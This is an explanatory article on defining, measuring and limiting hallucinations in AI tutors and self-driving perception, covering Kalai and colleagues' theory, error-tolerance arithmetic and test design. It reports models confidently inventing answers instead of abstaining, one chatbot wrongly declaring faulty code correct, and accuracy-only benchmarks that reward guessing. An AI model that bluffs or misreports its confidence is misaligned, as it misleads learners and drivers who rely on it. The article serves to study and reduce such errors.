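# Detecting and reducing AI hallucinations before deployment in education and self-driving vehicles

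## What counts as an AI hallucination and why it happens

An AI hallucination is an output that a system presents as fact even though the world or the system's input does not support it. The term became familiar through chatbots, which write fluently whether or not the content is true, and some engineers now also apply it to the software that cars use to perceive the road. For example, a mathematics tutor built on a language model may invent a formula, and a car's perception software may report a clear lane where a truck has stopped. The people releasing either system must first agree on what counts as a hallucination. They can then decide how many are tolerable, find out how many occur, and prevent or catch enough of them before release.

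### Three errors under one name

The clearest case of hallucination is a language model stating a falsehood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

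A language model can also hallucinate by contradicting a document it has been given. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. This is true of the real world, but it is a hallucination because the question was about the passage. An AI tutor that is supposed to teach from a set textbook can fail in the same way. Following earlier taxonomies, Kalai et al. call an error "intrinsic" when it contradicts the user's prompt and "extrinsic" when it contradicts the training data or external reality.

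A perception system makes an error about the scene when it reports a phantom object, which is not there, or misses a real one. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a car whose software stitches several cameras into one all-round view. An insect landed on the rear lens, and the software drew a giant fly that seemed to block the surroundings. If the software instead leaves out a real vehicle, the path looks clear.

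Not everyone would call all three hallucinations. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, apply the term only to language models that produce incorrect, contradictory or fabricated content. In computer vision the term is older, and *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) traces it to work from 2000 on sharpening low-resolution images, where inventing plausible detail was the goal. Its use for errors in a vehicle's perception is recent and unsettled. Nascimento and colleagues present it as an analogy, concede that the term has no universal definition, and borrow from psychology the idea of a perception without a stimulus. They count both the giant fly and a missed car as hallucinations, although the idea fits the missed car poorly because the car was there to be perceived. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) also writes of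 "perception hallucinations" but ties them to causes such as lens distortion and signal drift, whereas Nascimento and colleagues classify them by their effect on the car's representation of its surroundings.

*Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell, 2025) gives the widest definition. It includes any plausible-looking output that breaks a constraint, departs from desired behaviour or strays from the task, such as a route that runs against the flow of traffic. This breadth helps if a single model perceives, plans and steers. However, it also classes a merely inefficient plan as a hallucination, so a count of hallucinations mixes factual errors with poor driving. Limiting the definition to claims of fact avoids this problem.

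Disagreement over what counts as a hallucination makes results harder to interpret and combine. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* raises two questions about any claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%": what did the developer measure, and will the gain carry over to another setting? *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not combine their results into one figure, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

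### From words to text, and from sensors to steering

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, usually a likely one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

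The model doesn't look anything up during this loop unless the developer adds a search tool. An early mistake also tends to lead to more, because the model treats its own earlier words as part of the text to continue. Chakraborty and colleagues cite findings that an output is more likely to contain hallucinations when its earlier tokens already contain them.

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text in the style of its training data, but it has not been trained to be helpful or honest. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, often with the aim of reducing hallucinations.

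A conventional driving system processes information in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw signals, which perception software turns into a description of the scene, such as a cyclist, a van and a red light ahead. Planning software predicts how other road users will move and chooses a path. Control software converts the path into commands for the actuators that work the throttle, brakes and steering. The weak point is the handover from perception to planning. Nascimento and colleagues stress that the planner can treat a false object the same way as a real one, and it will brake for an object that isn't there or drive towards a car that the description omits.

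### Ground truth, precision, recall and calibration

Judging an output wrong requires ground truth, which is the correct answer or the actual scene, established independently of the system under test. It might be a birth register, a teacher's answer key, or a video frame in which people have marked every pedestrian by hand. Simulated scenes need no hand labeling because the simulator placed the cars.

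Recall and precision describe most of what can go wrong. Suppose 200 pedestrians cross in front of a test vehicle, and its perception system reports 190, of which 180 are real. Recall is the share of actual cases that the system finds, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Precision is the share of reported cases that are real, here 180 of 190, or about 95%. The 20 missed pedestrians lower recall, and the 10 false detections lower precision. A designer can usually raise one by lowering the other. For example, software that reports every shadow as a person will miss almost no pedestrians but will often make the vehicle brake when no one is there.

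Recall and precision also apply to a detector, which scores outputs by how likely they are to be wrong. If an AI tutor gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the detector flags 150 answers, including 80 of the wrong ones, its recall is 80% (80 of 100 wrong answers) and its precision is 53% (80 of 150 flagged answers).

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When a calibrated system gives answers at 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. A system can be calibrated without being accurate. For example, a system that assigned every date in the year a probability of 1/365 of being a person's birthday would be calibrated, but it would not help anyone find out when that birthday is.

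### Why a base model gets birthdays wrong

False statements in the training text are an obvious source of false output, but Kalai and his co-authors argue, first in a preprint and then in *Nature*, that a base model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. They reason that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, and that nobody can tell them apart when the facts follow no pattern.

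All plausible statements of some kind can be divided into a valid set V and an error set E. In a test built from these sets, half the examples are valid statements, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, half are random errors, and the task is to label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can be used for this task, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement is labeled valid if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise.

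Each way of failing the test reappears when the model writes. Say the model accepts an error. In the test that error carries a weight of only 1/(2|E|), but to pass the cut-off it must have a probability above 1/|E| of appearing in the model's own text, which is at least twice as much. Or say the model rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training text, and so a twentieth of the test. If its probabilities match the training text overall, about a tenth of its own output also lies below the cut-off. Valid statements can fill only a sliver of that tenth, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E| and errors far outnumber them. The remainder is false. Put together:

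error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

The second term is small when a question has many wrong answers and few right ones. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and one correct one. The third term, δ, is the gap between the share of the training text above the cut-off and the share of the model's output above it. For facts without any pattern, labelling is little better than chance, so the test error nears one half and the bound on false output approaches 100%.

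Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a rule of thumb in the later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

An estimate due to Alan Turing links the birthdays a model has seen only once to the ones it gets wrong, and the proof in the supplement to the *Nature* paper begins with it. In a random sample, the share of items that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. For example, if a fifth of a naturalist's catches are species she has caught only once, she should expect about a fifth of her next catches to be species she has never caught.

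Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. This 20% is a share of statements, not of people, so a celebrity whose birthday appears many times is counted each time. If questions about birthdays follow the same distribution that the statements were drawn from, roughly one in five will concern a person whose birthday never appeared in the training text. A calibrated base model states a date about as often as its training text does, and for these people it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. It therefore errs on about 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, of all the questions.

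The full theorem is a little weaker. It subtracts 2/364 because the number of wrong dates is limited, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N to allow for chance in a sample of N statements, and δ again. With δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million statements and below 8% for one million, so "20% in, 20% out" is a large-sample result. An error rate of 20% is also close to the lowest that calibration permits, since the theorem supplies a calibrated method that errs on barely more than 20% of questions when N is 100 million.

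### What the proof assumes, and the way out

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data are free of errors, that each fact has a single written form, and that questions arrive in the same proportions as in training. None of these assumptions holds in practice, and they expect each violation to raise the error rate. They also assume that facts are arbitrary, but where a pattern exists, a model can learn it and make fewer errors, which is why base models rarely misspell words. Where facts recur often, as with the capitals of countries, almost none appear only once, so the lower bound on the error rate is too low to be informative.

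An empty bound does not guarantee accuracy, though. Authors advertise their books and articles in many places, so references should seldom appear only once in the training data, yet invented references have been a notorious kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be at fault because it stores titles less reliably than an ordinary database. Letter counting shows the same weakness. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the word in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spells the word and correctly counts one D.

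The lower bound depends mainly on the assumption that the model is calibrated, in a slightly unusual sense. Here, δ compares the model's output with the training text, not with any confidence the model states to a user. Pretraining keeps δ small, because if too much or too little of the output lay above the cut-off, rescaling those probabilities would improve the model's predictions, so training would not yet have finished. An assistant that says "I don't know" whenever it lacks a birthday may state its confidence honestly, but such answers are far more common in its output than in the training text, so δ is large and the lower bound disappears.

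Abstention means declining to answer or handing the decision to someone else. Because models can abstain, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. Abstaining well does not require a large model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the preprint, notes that a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to estimate how reliable that knowledge is.

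Models differ enormously in how often they make up an answer instead of abstaining. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested each of 57 language models on 200 invented species names and explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. The share of names for which a model made up a classification ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. Both models are small, so size can't explain the difference. A program that answered "NA" to everything would score perfectly on this test but would be useless as a tutor. The difficulty is getting a model to abstain when it would otherwise be wrong while still answering the questions it can get right. Kalai and colleagues attribute some of the hallucinations that remain after post-training to tests that score "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer.

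### Why perception goes wrong

A comparison in OpenAI's post shows why this theory is not much help with self-driving cars. Given millions of photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", an algorithm can learn to tell the two apart, but no algorithm could learn to predict each pet's birthday from the same photographs. Seeing a road is mostly like telling cats from dogs, because the sensor data usually contains the evidence needed to recognise a pedestrian. Errors therefore have different causes.

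Unfamiliar scenes are one cause of hallucinations in self-driving vehicles, where the software has the evidence but misinterprets it. Chakraborty and colleagues note that driving software works well in the situations its designers anticipated but can perform poorly in others. They add that fixes can cause new problems, since a new rule may conflict with an old one and retraining may erase an earlier skill.

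Occlusion is closer to the missing birthday. If a parked van hides a child, no camera on that side of the van captures her, and a sensor's mounting position can leave a region permanently unseen. The gap becomes a hallucination when the software reports "nothing there" instead of "no view of that area".

Hardware can also be the cause. Nascimento and colleagues list damage to the image sensor, heat and mechanical shock that can shift a camera's alignment so that every object appears slightly out of place, and loose connections that fail only at certain temperatures. Such loose connections are hard to reproduce in a laboratory and can appear years after release in a car whose software passed every test, whereas a language model's stored parameters do not wear out.

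An overloaded processor in a self-driving car may produce a description in which every object is real and correctly labelled, but deliver it half a second late. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves seven metres in that time. This kind of delay has no real counterpart in a chatbot's factual errors.

Different faults can produce the same false description, so Nascimento and colleagues insert six kinds of error directly into what a simulated car perceives, without reproducing their causes. Abstaining is also harder for a vehicle than for an AI tutor. A tutor that declines a question has done enough for the moment, but a car in traffic has to do something, even if only slow down or hand over to a person. People who have been watching a machine drive tend to lose vigilance and respond late.

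## How reliable a tutor and a self-driving vehicle need to be

A developer can work out how many errors to tolerate before running a single test. The calculation starts from the harm that errors will do once people use the system:

expected harm = number of outputs × error rate × chance that nobody catches the error in time × severity

Severity is the average damage from an error that nobody catches, in whatever unit suits the case, such as lost marks or deaths. Turning the formula round gives the highest error rate that keeps the harm within a chosen limit:

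tolerable error rate = acceptable harm ÷ (number of outputs × chance that nobody catches the error × severity)

Testing can't determine how much harm is acceptable, because that is a value judgement. One natural choice is the level of harm that people already cause doing the same job. The other factors are matters of fact, though a developer often has to estimate them before release. The chance that nobody catches an error is probably the easiest to get wrong, because developers may assume that a pupil, teacher or safety driver will notice most mistakes.

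### When a tutor gives a wrong answer

Suppose an AI tutor gives each pupil 200 explanations a year, and the school accepts one uncaught wrong explanation per pupil per year. If pupils catch 80% of errors, the tutor can be wrong in 1/(200 × 0.2), or 2.5%, of its explanations. If they catch only 15%, the limit drops to 1/(200 × 0.85), or about 0.6%. For scale, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that human tutors flagged factual errors in five of 3,617 messages drafted by Google's tutoring model LearnLM.

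The 15% figure comes from an experiment in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether learners notice factual errors in a chatbot's answers and what happens to their learning when they don't. The numbers appear in a press release from the lead author's university, Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). The team built a chatbot for introductory statistics, programmed it to make specific errors on the topics it taught, and recruited 177 college students and adult learners. Participants worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines. They could report a problem using a button under every response, and they earned a small bonus for doing so. On average, they had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Participants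 who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% in a control group whose chatbot made none.

Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, so 15% is a low estimate of how many errors they noticed. However, their scores suggest that most did not notice. The study was also quasi-experimental, so the comparison relies partly on statistical adjustment for differences between learners. A wrong answer on a practice problem can come from copying the chatbot once, without any lasting misconception, although Li and colleagues report that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and the learners' belief in their own ability.

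In a second experiment, by contrast, learners improved even when AI feedback was always wrong. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, each of which solved twelve mathematics problems. One group received no feedback. The other three received AI-generated feedback that was never wrong, wrong half the time or always wrong. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who got none. They also spent more time on the task and felt more confused. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result.

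This is evidence against assuming that every wrong answer does harm, but it applies poorly to a tutor that is usually right. Learners can easily notice that feedback is unreliable when it is wrong twelve times out of twelve. If a tutor makes one error in 200 explanations, its users have good reason to trust the wrong one too. The group with half its feedback wrong is closer to this second case, and Steinbach and colleagues list no significant gain for it. The tests before and after each lesson also used identical questions, so they didn't measure whether learners could apply what they had learned to a new problem.

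Outside the laboratory, it is hard to separate the effect of a chatbot's errors from the effect of relying on it. In an early experiment in Turkish schools, pupils who had practised with ChatGPT did worse on a later test. KQED, a US public broadcaster, reported that the chatbot had solved only half of the mathematics problems correctly, using a wrong method in 42% of cases and making arithmetic errors in 8%. The researchers mainly blamed the pupils' habit of asking for the answer, but thought the errors might have contributed. Current models are much better at school mathematics, but pupils can rely just as heavily on correct answers.

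### Why novices miss errors

To check a tutor's answer, a novice needs the knowledge they came to the tutor to learn. Some participants in the statistics experiment compared the chatbot's answer with what they already knew and stopped checking if they found no conflict. Others assumed the chatbot knew more than they did because it wrote confidently. According to Stevens Institute of Technology, participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

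Students can also spot some errors much more easily than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams. In one case the model brought birds and fish into a question about owning dogs and cats, which a student who has read the question will spot. In six others it explained when to use two measures of correlation, Pearson's and Spearman's, but left out that Spearman's also suits ordinal data, such as rankings. A student who doesn't already know this would not notice the omission. The paper assumes, plausibly, that convincing errors like this do more lasting damage than obvious ones, but it did not follow the students to test this.

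A wrong answer can lead a learner to believe there is nothing left to solve. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes an experiment with GPT-3.5, now long outdated, on exercises that the researchers had designed to make it fail. One participant asked it several times to correct faulty code. Each attempt failed, and its final response was that the code had no faults. The participant then ended the session.

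Students report that they often judge whether an answer is a hallucination by impression, without checking it. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students which hallucinations they had met and how they recognised them. The most common complaint was about wrong or invented sources. Of the 96 usable comments on how to recognise a hallucination, 46% described some kind of verification. The rest described judging the answer on sight, for example as illogical, too long or too general. Of the comments that described verification, 30% involved going back to the same model, for instance to ask how confident it was. Roughly a third of all the comments therefore described a check against something outside the model, such as lecture slides or a test run of the code.

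These were senior students in a technical subject, so younger pupils may well check less. Like any questionnaire, the survey also misses hallucinations that students didn't notice. Several students misunderstood the cause, too. They thought the model searches an internal database and invents something when the search fails. Someone who believes this might take a detailed answer as a sign that the search succeeded.

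The chance of catching an error also varies between learners. In the statistics experiment, people with little experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers reported fewer errors, and wrong answers lowered practice scores more for participants with less prior knowledge. A limit of 0.6% that protects the average pupil may therefore be too loose for the pupils who most need a tutor. Tiffany Li, who led the study, suggests waiting until students have learned the basics before giving them the chatbot.

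Changing how the chatbot writes helps a little. In a follow-up experiment, Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that shorter answers helped learners detect errors involving a logical fallacy, though the learners consulted other sources no more than before. When the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every answer, fewer people adopted its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. This isn't surprising, because learners can't use a warning that appears on every answer to decide which ones to doubt.

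### When the error is a grade

A pupil who gets a wrong hint can try it, fail and ask again, but a wrong grade goes into a record that other people act on and may use to decide who passes a course. Pupils also use grades to judge whether they have anything left to learn. Graders can mark right answers wrong or wrong answers right, and students notice the first error far more often.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, studied a programming course in which students explained short pieces of Python code in plain English and software marked each explanation right or wrong. They analysed 36 online surveys and 29 interviews. Each participant answered a set of practice questions, received marks and feedback, and then answered slightly altered versions of the questions. To produce enough marking errors, the researchers had the software mark two of the questions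 right and two wrong, whatever the participant wrote.

| Grading error | Setting | Share of cases in which the student judged the answer correctly despite the mark | Correct on the follow-up question after this error | Correct on the follow-up question after a correct mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer marked right | Survey | 4% | 10% | 32% |
| Wrong answer marked right | Interview | 32% | 28% | 37% |
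| Right answer marked wrong | Survey | 53% | 32% | 77% |
| Right answer marked wrong | Interview | 78% | 73% | 78% |

The last column gives the fair comparison, with students whose answers were equally right or wrong but were marked correctly. Students who were marked "right" often skipped the feedback, even though it included model answers. The interviewees, who had to explain their thinking aloud, caught more errors and lost less by them. The 4% figure is probably too low, because 17 of the 36 survey participants admitted that they hadn't reported every error they noticed. The survey figures for right answers marked wrong rest on only 19 cases. Knowing the subject doesn't reliably protect students. The stronger ones were worse at noticing an undeserved "right", possibly because they were more confident in their wrong answers.

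The software in the course was about 87% accurate. If it graded 20 short answers from each of 600 students, it would get about 1,560 marks wrong. Suppose half of these were too harsh and half too generous. At the survey's rates, students would notice about 410 of the harsh marks and 30 of the generous ones, leaving about 1,120 wrong marks unnoticed. The 30 generous marks might also go uncorrected, since few students appeal against a mark in their favour.

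The course's teaching assistants were about as accurate as the software, so a school that accepts their marking already accepts an error rate of about 13%. That may be fine for quizzes worth 2% of the final grade, as in this course, but it would be hard to defend for an exam that decides who gets into university.

Teachers are well placed to catch errors that students miss, but they can only correct the errors they see. *Don't Forget the Teachers* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2025) reports interviews with 23 educators and six providers of educational software, conducted between November 2023 and February 2024. The providers concentrated on faults in a model's output, including hallucinations. The educators felt best equipped to deal with those faults and worried more about effects on learning, workload and inequality, though most of them already had a favourable view of language models.

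An experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece gives a reason to doubt that confidence. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each teacher an exercise marked 5 out of 10. They randomly attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI system. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was clearly 8 in one version of the exercise and 2 in the other. The teachers then gave their own mark, and anyone who kept the 5 would be 3 points off.

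When the mark was too harsh, the teachers ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After statistical adjustment, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, it made no significant difference who the teachers thought had given it. The size of the remaining error matters more for setting a tolerable rate than the effect of the AI label. Even with the correct answers in front of them, teachers were still about half as far from the fair mark as if they had changed nothing. They may take more care in practice, because this was a survey and no real pupil was affected.

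A right of appeal helps correct marks that are too low. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher recalls that the tool docked points a few times for work it had missed, usually because a screenshot had cut off the edge of the page. The students complained, and the teacher checked the work and restored the points. The teacher also found that students were much more willing to challenge the AI's marks than a person's.

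### Why seconds matter on the road

The obvious benchmark for a self-driving vehicle is the human driver. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died on the road in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles (about one death per 91 million miles). Newer federal figures in Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) put the national rate for January to June 2026 at 1.02. The rate tends to climb over the year, so this half-year figure does not show a further fall from 1.10. In 2014, it rose from 0.99 in the first quarter to 1.17 in the last, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency.

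These rates cover all roads, weather and drivers, including drunk drivers, so they may be the wrong target for a vehicle that drives only in one city in good weather. They also leave out injuries, which are far more common than deaths and need a separate limit.

To turn the death rate into a tolerable error rate, suppose that a vehicle encounters one pedestrian per mile and that its developer allows missed pedestrians to cause a tenth as many deaths as human drivers cause in total, or 0.11 per 100 million miles. Suppose also that half of the misses end in a collision, because another sensor or the pedestrian prevents the rest, and that one collision in ten is fatal. The tolerable rate is then 0.11/(100 million × 0.5 × 0.1), or about one missed pedestrian in 45 million encounters. All of these inputs except the human death rate are invented, but no plausible change to them would bring the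 limit close to the tutor's 0.6%. Confirming such a low rate on the road would also require driving an enormous distance.

A "miss" in this calculation means overlooking a pedestrian for long enough to matter. A test of perception software may instead count misses per frame (a single camera image). At ten frames a second, software that misses an object in 0.01% of frames does so about every 17 minutes. If the vehicle averaged 30 miles per hour with an object always in view, this would happen about 11 million times in the distance over which human drivers cause one death. The vehicle would match human drivers only if no more than one in 11 million of these misses were fatal.

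Missing an object in a single frame is usually harmless. Each miss lasts a tenth of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres. Tracking software, which follows objects from one frame to the next, can also treat a pedestrian it detected a moment ago as still there.

Longer gaps in detection can cause a collision. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is 30 metres from a pedestrian standing in the road. Under hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 14 metres to stop. If the software misses her for one second, the car travels another 14 metres before braking and stops about two metres short of her. If it misses her for two seconds, the car has only two metres left to brake and hits her at about 46 km/h. Anyone who is supposed to catch the error has about 1.2 seconds to notice it and start braking, whereas a pupil who has learned a wrong formula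 can be corrected any time before the exam.

Whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame, such as glare or an unusual posture, is usually still there in the next frame, a tenth of a second later, so misses tend to come in runs. If misses were independent, with a 0.01% chance in each frame, the probability of a miss in all 20 frames of a given two seconds would be 1 in 10⁸⁰. Let q be the chance that a miss carries over to the next frame. A run of misses then begins in 0.01% × (1 − q) of frames, and a share q¹⁹ of those runs lasts at least two seconds.

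| Chance that a miss carries over (q) | Frames missed overall | Average time between two-second runs, driving non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent misses) | 0.01% | Effectively never |
| 50% | 0.01% | About 33 years |
| 90% | 0.01% | About 21 hours |

A per-frame miss rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the software is reliable enough. With a rate of 0.01%, nearly all of its misses might be harmless, or it might fail to detect a person for two seconds straight almost every day. A developer has to limit how often runs of missed frames of a given length occur, or how often the software fails per encounter with a pedestrian or vehicle.

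### Does education tolerate more error?

A tutor can acceptably give a wrong hint thousands of times as often as a self-driving vehicle can overlook a pedestrian, even if pupils catch hardly any of the tutor's errors. A single wrong hint does little damage, and a later lesson or a look at the textbook can undo it.

How reliable an AI grader needs to be is less clear. A wrong grade isn't fatal, but a student who fails a course because of one may lose a year, and neither students nor teachers reliably correct such errors. How much error is tolerable depends on what the grade is used to decide and on whether a person will review it if the student objects. A school could reasonably use the same grader for homework but not for final exams.

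The claim is also weaker when one error reaches many pupils. A teacher who misremembers a formula misleads a class, while an AI tutor can give the same wrong formula to every pupil who asks, in every school that uses it. The harm calculation treats a thousand pupils with the same misconception the same as a thousand pupils with different ones. The shared error is arguably even preferable, because it's easier to find. If each pupil independently has a 15% chance of reporting it, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 20 pupils will, and one correction then fixes it for everybody.

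But that argument holds only if someone reads the reports and pupils notice errors independently of one another. If an explanation is wrong in a way that novices can't see, the twentieth pupil is no more likely to notice than the first. A shared error also undermines one of the easiest checks a pupil has, asking a classmate, who may have learned the same wrong thing from the same tutor.

An average error rate can hide this kind of clustering in a tutor just as it does in a vehicle. If one topic makes up 0.5% of questions, a tutor could get every question on that topic wrong, get everything else right, and still meet the 0.6% limit. To rule this out, a school has to set a limit for each topic as well.

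## Measuring the error rate before release

Once a school or vehicle developer has set its limits, a tester has to check whether the system stays within them. The procedure is much the same in both fields. The tester samples questions or scenes from the intended use, establishes the ground truth for each, runs the system exactly as users will get it, grades the outputs, and reports the error rate with an uncertainty interval.

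### Drawing the sample and running the test

The test sample has to match what users will ask. Suppose 90% of pupils' questions to a mathematics tutor are about arithmetic, where it errs 1% of the time, and 10% are about proofs, where it errs 15% of the time. In use, the tutor will get 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15%, or 2.4%, of questions wrong. A test with equal numbers of each kind would give a rate of 8%, and a test of arithmetic alone would give 1%. A school with a separate error limit for proofs may still need extra proof questions to judge whether the tutor meets it. The tester then calculates the overall rate by weighting each topic's error rate by its share of real use.

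Before release there are no records of real use, so the tutor's test questions have to come from a similar setting, such as a pilot class, with the misspellings and half-finished sentences left in. Some questions should be unanswerable, like a geometry problem that lacks a necessary length, to test whether the tutor abstains when it should. A vehicle developer samples drives from the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times of day it designed the vehicle for.

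Experts should write down the correct answers before they see the system's outputs, since a fluent answer can sway them. It also helps to have two experts answer part of the sample separately. If they disagree on 3% of the answers, the test can't confirm an error rate of 0.6%.

The test must use the same model version, instructions, documents and filters as the released product. Instructions alone can change the error rate. Kalai and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Given only the question, the model got 21% wrong and declined to answer 63%. When it was also told that only correct answers earn credit and that it should make its best guess, it got 77% wrong and declined fewer than 2%.

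A measured error rate needs an interval because another sample would have given a slightly different rate. If an AI tutor gets 4 of 200 explanations wrong, its measured error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of 0.8% to 5.0%. The method for calculating this interval captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. A school with a limit of 2.5% therefore can't tell whether the tutor meets it. Even with 40 errors in 2,000 explanations, the interval would be 1.5% to 2.7%, which still includes the school's limit.

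### Three error rates from one test

Two testers can grade the same answers identically and still report very different error rates if they divide by different totals. In a 2025 OpenAI post, Kalai and colleagues compared the SimpleQA results of two models that are no longer current, GPT-5-thinking-mini (called GPT-5-mini in their later paper) and the older o4-mini. The last two rows below are derived from their figures.

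| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, per question asked | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, per answer given | 26/48 = 54% | 75/99 = 76% |
| Wrong, per question not answered correctly | 26/78 = 33% | 75/76 = 99% |

The harm calculation should use errors per question asked if its number of outputs includes questions the tutor declines. Errors per answer given is the chance that an answer on a pupil's screen is wrong. The last rate measures how readily a model guesses when it can't produce the right answer, and can be misleading if read as an overall error rate. For example, a model that gets 990 of 1,000 questions right and guesses wrongly on the other ten scores 100% on this measure but errs on only 1% of questions.

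Long answers complicate the count further. If an explanation contains ten factual claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 10% of explanations will contain an error. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, includes a test of legal work in which any material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero.

Researchers also disagree about which outputs to count as errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of the papers defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had.

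Kim and colleagues recommend reporting the two separately, which is sensible as long as readers see both figures. Otherwise a tutor that hedged every answer would appear to make no errors. They also suggest asking each question in about ten paraphrases. If the model answers any of them correctly, better prompting may be enough to fix the error. If it answers none correctly, it probably needs outside documents or further training.

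### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Many benchmarks report only accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. By that measure, o4-mini scores higher, 24% to 22%, despite making nearly three times as many errors. A wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. But its grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 points out of 10 for a reply that doesn't help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some hallucinations. Developers use such scores to choose models and training methods, so their choices tend to favour guessing.

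Some school exams solve this problem by deducting marks for wrong answers. Give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong one. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × L

points from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Call that break-even confidence t. Solving for L gives the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t)

A tester who wants answers only above 50% confidence should deduct 1 point per error. For 75% confidence the penalty is 3 points, and for 90% it is 9. Applied to the SimpleQA figures, in points per 100 questions, the penalties give:

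| Break-even confidence t | Penalty L | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy alone) | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 22 − 26 = −4 | 24 − 75 = −51 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 22 − 78 = −56 | 24 − 225 = −201 |

Any penalty above about 0.04 points puts GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. But a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would score zero and beat both models at either of the penalties shown.

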